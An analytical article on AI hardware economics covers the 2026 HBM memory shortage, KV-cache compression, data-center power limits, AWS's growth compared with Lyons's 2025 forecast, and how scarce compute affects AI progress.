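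However, delays in building factories also drive the hog cycle. They keep prices high, which leads every supplier to build, and the new plants then open at about the same time. Lyons recognized this and said Micron's investments felt like what always happens. Sekar thought that executives had learned from earlier busts and were holding back supply, although current profits give them a strong reason to expand. Micron's gross margin reached 84.9% in the quarter it reported in June, according to S&P Global (2026), and the company expected about 86% in the next. It spent $7.8 billion on new capacity and equipment that quarter, less than a third of the cash its operations brought in, so it could afford to build much faster.

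The shortage will therefore probably last through 2027, and whether it continues will become clear in 2028 or soon after. Three-year agreements signed in early 2026 expire in 2029, when the new factories should be near full production. Sekar was bullish about the next year or two but said he didn't know about five years out. Lyons claimed that a sudden crash might be avoidable, which is compatible with a slower fall in prices.

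### Ways to use less HBM

Higher prices also encourage engineers to reduce the need for HBM. In late March 2026 Google publicized TurboQuant, a method of compressing the KV cache. This cache holds intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model's context, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them each time it produces a new token. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of users, and it is usually stored in HBM.

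In the March 27 episode, *ARM AGI CPU has entered the chat, TurboQuant thrashes memory stocks*, Sekar explained how TurboQuant works. Each entry in the cache is a list of numbers, and a few very large ones make the list hard to compress. TurboQuant first multiplies the list by a random matrix, which spreads the large values evenly. It then describes the numbers by angle and distance instead of ordinary coordinates. The angles cluster around a few values, so each number needs only about three bits instead of 16. Google reported that TurboQuant shrank the cache sixfold with hardly any loss of accuracy.

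Investors took this as bad news for memory makers. SK Hynix fell 6% and Samsung nearly 5%, according to The Chip Brief's *Google just shook the memory market here is what actually happened*. Lyons, a former product manager, thought they had it backwards. If an engineer told him the cache had shrunk by half, he said, he would ask for a context of two million tokens instead of one million. A cloud company could also serve more users on the same hardware. The Chip Brief reports that Morgan Stanley came to a similar view and expected contexts four to eight times longer.

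The method shrinks the cache by a factor of six but not the model's weights, so total memory use falls by less. Suppose the weights and the cache each take up 216 of an accelerator's 432 gigabytes. Compression shrinks the cache to 36 gigabytes, and the same work then needs 252 gigabytes, or 42% less. While accelerators are scarce, a provider will nearly always use the freed space to hold more context, up to six times as much as before. Sekar added that the Chinese company DeepSeek had already cut the size of the cache in early 2025, and the industry still wanted more HBM afterwards. Demand might have grown even faster without DeepSeek's savings, though, which weakens the precedent. Lyons also said that compression makes older accelerators more useful. Owners who keep them running longer can put off buying new ones.

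Providers can also move the cache to cheaper storage. DeepSeek's v4 model offloads it to flash, according to the notes to the May episode. Flash is slower, so it suits conversations that are waiting for a user better than ones in progress. It had also become expensive, and Sekar put the price rise at around 60% in the first quarter.

Another approach is to keep data in SRAM, the fast memory built into the computing die. Sekar said a Groq chip that relies on SRAM has a bandwidth of 80 terabytes a second, ten times his figure for HBM. But SRAM takes up a lot of space on leading-edge silicon, so a designer who uses it to replace HBM avoids the memory shortage but needs more of TSMC's wafers, which are also scarce. Lyons expects systems to keep using both, with the most valuable data in the fastest memory.

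The startup MatX combines them on one chip. Its chief executive, Reiner Pope, told Lyons in *Reiner Pope (MatX)*, an interview from April 9, that MatX keeps the model's weights in SRAM and the KV cache in HBM. The chip then spends none of its HBM bandwidth on loading weights. Pope also argued that answering quickly frees up HBM capacity. He based this on Little's law, a result from the study of queues:

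requests in progress = requests arriving per second × seconds each one takes.

If 20 requests arrive each second and each takes ten seconds, 200 are in progress at any time. If each uses 2 gigabytes of cache, together they fill 400 gigabytes. A chip that finishes each request in five seconds has 100 in progress and needs 200 gigabytes to produce the same number of answers. It can use the other 200 gigabytes for longer contexts.

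The mathematics is sound, but it covers only the time when the chip is working on a request. Pope said that a model's context has to stay in some kind of memory while it waits for a person to reply or a program to finish, and that some programs run for hours. Faster chips don't shorten that wait. MatX also doesn't plan to buy less HBM. Pope wants to at least match Nvidia on HBM capacity and bandwidth so that customers lose nothing by switching. His design would get more answers out of each gigabyte, which helps if demand for answers is limited. He was also describing his own product, and he named manufacturing at large scale as a challenge still ahead.

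### What memory costs AMD

AMD has bet more heavily on memory capacity than Nvidia. Its Helios rack holds 31 terabytes of HBM4, which AMD says is 50% more than Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, so customers can run larger models or longer contexts on it. Each $1 increase in the price per gigabyte adds $432 to the cost of an MI455X GPU and about $31,000 to a Helios rack, compared with about $20,700 for Nvidia's rack. An increase in HBM prices therefore hurts AMD more, unless it can charge for the additional capacity.

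AMD is also less able to absorb such costs than its suppliers are to impose them. AMD (2026) reported a gross margin of 54% for the second quarter, or 56% after its usual adjustments, compared with Micron's 84.9%. These figures cover each company as a whole, including AMD's processors and Micron's ordinary DRAM, but they do show that Micron was doing better than AMD in mid-2026.

AMD kept growing despite costly memory. Its data-center revenue rose 97% in the third quarter to $8.5 billion, and Kovar reports that the quarter was the most profitable in the company's history. Strong sales of server processors, which carry no HBM, helped. Margins on the accelerators are harder to judge because they usually start low for reasons other than memory costs. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in late 2025 that margins on data-center GPUs tend to improve after a new product's transition period, according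 to TrendForce. The MI455X was still in that period in late 2026, so a weak margin on it wouldn't by itself show that the cost of HBM was the cause.

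## Data-center power and the pace of AI growth

### What a gigawatt can run

A data center can run short of usable power because too little electricity is generated, the grid can't carry it to the site, or the building, transformers or cooling aren't finished. A new gas turbine doesn't help a campus that is still waiting for its substation, and a connected campus can't use its electricity until the cooling works. A delay in any of these leaves accelerators in storage. Some buildings also have power but no chips to use it.

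Companies measure data centers in gigawatts, which convert roughly into accelerators. In *Power as the Next Physics Wall for AI*, the Semi Doped episode from May 8, 2026, Sekar said that a rack of AI accelerators draws 100 to 120 kilowatts, compared with 10 to 20 for a rack in the cloud era. Nvidia's main Blackwell rack holds 72 GPUs. If cooling and conversion losses take a fifth of a site's power, then one gigawatt runs

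1,000,000 kW × 0.8 ÷ 120 kW per rack × 72 GPUs per rack = 480,000 GPUs.

A gigawatt can power about half a million Blackwell GPUs, at roughly 2 kilowatts each, including their share of the networking and cooling. At 100 kilowatts per rack, it could power 576,000. The planned 600-kilowatt Kyber racks would cut the number of racks from 6,667 to 1,333, which would save floor space but not electricity.

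In *GTC 2026 recap*, Lockwood (2026) scaled up the cost of a 450-megawatt Microsoft site to $7.7 billion per gigawatt, or perhaps $10 billion at 2026 prices. That comes to $16,000 to $21,000 per GPU. Accelerators alone cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), so Lockwood's figure probably leaves out most of the chips. If so, leaving a building empty wastes less money than leaving its accelerators in a warehouse, and the accelerators also lose value faster. A company that can't get both chips and power on time has good reason to secure the power first.

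Analysts disagree about whether power or chips will limit the industry. Two investors at Caledon Investment Partners argue in Long River's *Brian Mushonga and Will Thrower* that energy infrastructure is now the biggest constraint, listing turbines, transformers, permits and skilled labor among the bottlenecks. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis thinks chipmaking tools matter more in the long run. According to Longport's summary of his views, ASML makes about 70 of its most advanced lithography machines a year and will make barely more than 100 in 2030. Chip output can grow faster than ASML's annual production because the machines already in factories keep working, but more electricity can't make up for a shortage of machines.

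The gap between spending and new power doesn't settle whether power limits the pace of AI growth. In a March 2026 interview with Dylan Patel, Dwarkesh Patel noted that four hyperscalers planned to spend $600 billion that year, enough to rent close to 50 gigawatts of computing for a year, far more than they were adding. But the companies were buying computing, not renting it. If buying a gigawatt costs as much as renting one for three years, the same money buys fewer than 17 gigawatts. Some of the money also pays for sites that won't open for years.

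### Lyons's case against AWS

Lyons applied the power problem to a single company in *AWS Is Missing the AI Infra Moment*, which Creative Strategies published on August 21, 2025. Lyons argued that Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), was losing ground to Microsoft and Google just as AI demand took off. His argument has four steps:

1. Amazon depends on AWS for its profit. In the second quarter of 2025, AWS brought in 18% of Amazon's revenue but 53% of its operating profit. Google Cloud earned only about 9% of its parent company's.
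2. Amazon's share price depends on AWS growing. Investors paid 32 times earnings for Amazon and 11 times for the retailer Target, and Lyons thought only a fast-growing cloud business could justify the difference.
3. AWS was growing more slowly than its rivals. He put its growth at 17%, compared with 32% for Google Cloud and 39% for Microsoft's cloud.
4. AWS was short of GPUs and power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that "the single biggest constraint is power" and that a full solution would take several quarters. Lyons said this sounded like an eternity, because rivals with more capacity could lock in customers in the meantime.

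Jassy supplied the evidence of a shortage, but it was Lyons who concluded that AWS would lose its place in the market because of it. The growth rates, 17% for AWS and 32% for Google Cloud, make AWS look weaker than it was. AWS was the larger business, and on Lyons's figures it added about $4.5 billion of quarterly revenue over the year, while Google Cloud added about $3.3 billion. A shortage explains AWS's slower growth only if AWS was shorter of capacity than its rivals, and Lyons inferred that mostly from the growth rates themselves.

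SemiAnalysis made the opposite forecast 13 days later. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Amazon’s AI Resurgence*, agreed that AWS had fallen behind but gave different reasons. AWS's custom networking performed worse than the alternatives and delayed its Nvidia systems. AWS also lacked a customer as large as OpenAI, which was spending more than $10 billion on cloud computing, all of it with Microsoft. AWS's main AI customer, Anthropic, spent less than half as much as OpenAI and gave a large share of that to Google.

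They predicted that AWS's growth would pass 20% by the end of 2025, because Amazon was finishing three campuses for Anthropic with over 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. The buildings looked complete from above, but Amazon wasn't yet earning much from them, partly because it had trouble assembling systems with its own Trainium accelerators. So while Jassy was blaming power, some of Amazon's newest sites seem to have been held up by a lack of working hardware.

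### What happened to AWS

SemiAnalysis was right about the direction of AWS's growth, and AWS grew much faster than the forecast required. The table compares the quarter Lyons wrote about with the latest results from Amazon (2026).

| AWS | Q2 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $30.9 billion | $46.0 billion |
| Growth over a year | 17% | 39% |
| Operating profit | $10.2 billion | $17.8 billion |
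| Share of Amazon's operating profit | 53% | 63% |

AWS's growth had sped up for six quarters in a row, according to 鲍奕龙's *亚马逊电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the October earnings call. By that count, the recovery began in the same quarter Lyons used to show that AWS was losing momentum. The first step in his argument still holds, because Amazon depends on AWS even more than it did.

The shortage persisted. AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of power in 2025 and expected to double its total by the end of 2027, but Jassy told shareholders in April 2026 that it still couldn't meet all its demand, according to Network World's *AI demand is so high, AWS customers are trying to buy out* (2026). Two large customers had asked to buy all of the year's available capacity on Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor. In October, Jassy said AWS was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and customers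 were taking the capacity almost as fast, D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. At that rate, AWS would install about 2.25 million chips a year. They would need 4.7 gigawatts if each used as much power as a Blackwell GPU, but many are smaller Trainium chips that probably need less.

Lyons was therefore right that AWS was short of capacity but wrong about what would follow. A company can be unable to meet demand and still grow quickly, as long as it keeps adding capacity. By May 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* that Amazon had secured more power than any cloud company except Google and would build the most capacity in 2025, 2026 and 2027. They were defending their own earlier prediction. They conceded that Google Cloud was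 growing at more than 60%, so Lyons's point about faster-growing rivals still applied to Google.

AI accelerators don't explain all of the recovery. SemiAnalysis estimated that AI brought in only 10% of AWS's revenue in early 2026, compared with 36% at Google Cloud. The memory shortage may even have helped. In *CapEx is just Memory Tax Now, Deepseek V4 NAND impact*, the May 4 episode of Semi Doped, Lyons relayed Jassy's explanation that memory makers were serving the largest buyers first, so companies that couldn't get parts for their own servers were moving to the cloud sooner.

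The growth has been expensive. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on capital investments in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, and its free cash flow over the past 12 months was negative $42.4 billion. Its shares fell 7% after the October results. AWS has an order backlog of $578 billion, about three years of revenue at its current rate. This suggests that customers will use the new capacity, if they can pay for what they have ordered.

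### Agents and who buys the hardware

Lyons expects demand to keep growing because of AI agents, which work through long tasks by running programs and using other tools. In the March 20 episode with Sekar, he called agents the long-awaited "killer app" for generative AI. His evidence came from coding, and he acknowledged that agents might not be used much beyond it. Amazon reported that the number of tokens processed by its Bedrock service grew nearly 17-fold in a year, but it didn't say how many came from agents.

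At Nvidia's GTC conference that month, Jensen Huang said that engineers would soon get a token budget along with their laptop, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia GTC 2026* (2026). Lyons thought an engineer with $10,000 of tokens a month might use them up in a week and then have to work without an agent for the other three. So at an analyst session he asked Huang whether companies would buy tokens for every employee or buy "token generators", meaning the machines themselves.

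He had in mind a Dell workstation that has a data-center GPU and costs about $120,000. He compared the $480,000 price of four with the $1 million a year that a team might spend on tokens. If the machines last four years, they cost $120,000 a year plus electricity and upkeep, so they could pay for themselves by replacing about an eighth of the tokens. Sekar objected that the supply wouldn't be unlimited, because each machine produces only so many tokens a second. Engineers would have to take turns, as they already do with licenses for chip-design software.

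Huang expected companies to use the cloud for the best models and their own machines for sensitive data and for smaller models trained on that data. Nvidia can sell the GPUs either way, so he had little reason to favor one.

The choice affects how much hardware the world needs. A machine that a team uses 40 hours a week is busy 24% of the time. If a cloud provider keeps the same GPU busy 60% of the time by sharing it among customers, producing the same number of tokens on office machines takes two and a half times as many GPUs. Agents that work overnight would narrow the gap. By May, Lyons was describing companies that had to use the cloud because they couldn't get memory, which suggests that the shortage was holding back his alternative to the cloud.

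### Spending that buys no extra computing

In the May 4 episode, Lyons put the four largest hyperscalers' 2026 capital spending at nearly $700 billion, up from about $500 billion in 2025. He was "very bullish" on higher spending when it bought more computing, because he believes more computing produces more intelligence. He took the busy messages from ChatGPT and Claude Code as a sign that providers needed more accelerators.

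He was less sure about spending that only covered higher prices. Microsoft's $25 billion for costlier components was about 13% of the $190 billion it planned to spend in 2026. Lyons and Sekar called this a "memory tax". Four days later, Lyons compared it to paying $2.50 for a gallon of milk that had cost $2 the day before. If the other three companies faced the same price increases as Microsoft, the four would get about $610 billion worth of equipment at the old prices, so their real spending would rise by about 22% rather than 40%.

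Lyons wondered whether the tax might be "the straw that breaks the camel's back" for finance chiefs. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in February that investors had already driven down Microsoft's share price because its spending rose but its cloud growth didn't. Yet Amazon raised its 2026 budget by another $20 billion in July and expects to spend significantly more in 2027. So far higher prices have reduced what companies get for their money but haven't stopped them from spending more.

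### Scarce hardware and the pace of AI

A shortage of accelerators most directly limits how much computing is installed. AI use can grow faster than installed computing because better software gets more work out of each chip. Bedrock's token volume rose 17-fold in a year, while AWS doesn't expect to double its power until the end of 2027. Better software doesn't account for all of that difference, because newer chips also do more work per watt and Amazon may have shifted capacity to Bedrock from other services.

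The capability of the best models is harder to tie to hardware. Lyons thinks more computing brings more intelligence. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* supports this view, calling computing "the key to AI progress", but it also counts better algorithms and data as important. On this view, a shortage of computing slows improvement in the best models by limiting the size of a lab's training runs and the number of experiments it can run.

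Efficiency gains work against that. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold drop, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate, so the rate varies a lot between tests. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) ranged from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year.

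The finding is about repeating what models can already do. It is less help to a lab that wants a better model than any that exists, although some of the same techniques also make training cheaper. The table shows how long a lab with slower hardware growth would need to match one year's progress by a lab whose hardware grows fourfold a year. For illustration, it assumes that training efficiency triples each year.

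| Hardware growth per year | Running existing capabilities (efficiency up 13-fold) | Training better models (efficiency up threefold) |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 12 months | 12 months |
| Twofold | about 15 months | about 17 months |
| None | about 18 months | about 27 months |

Even with no new hardware, the lab could soon offer today's capabilities to many more people, but its next model would take more than twice as long. The calculation assumes that cheaper answers need less computing. Thinner profit margins could instead explain part of the price drop, but SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's margin on running its models rose from 38% in 2025 to around 65% in 2026. The table also assumes that efficiency keeps improving at the same rate during a shortage, which may be too optimistic because researchers need accelerators to test new methods.

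Existing capabilities can also spread to consumer hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer GPU trail the frontier by a year or less. A delay in connecting a new data-center campus to power therefore does little to keep last year's capabilities from people who own such a GPU.

The leading labs have so far avoided much of the slowdown by taking a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If that continued, its annualized spending would rise from about $40 billion to $640 billion in two years, nearly as much as the four hyperscalers' entire capital spending in 2026. Unless factories and power companies expand much faster, its spending growth will have to slow within a few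 years, and better models will then depend more on efficiency.
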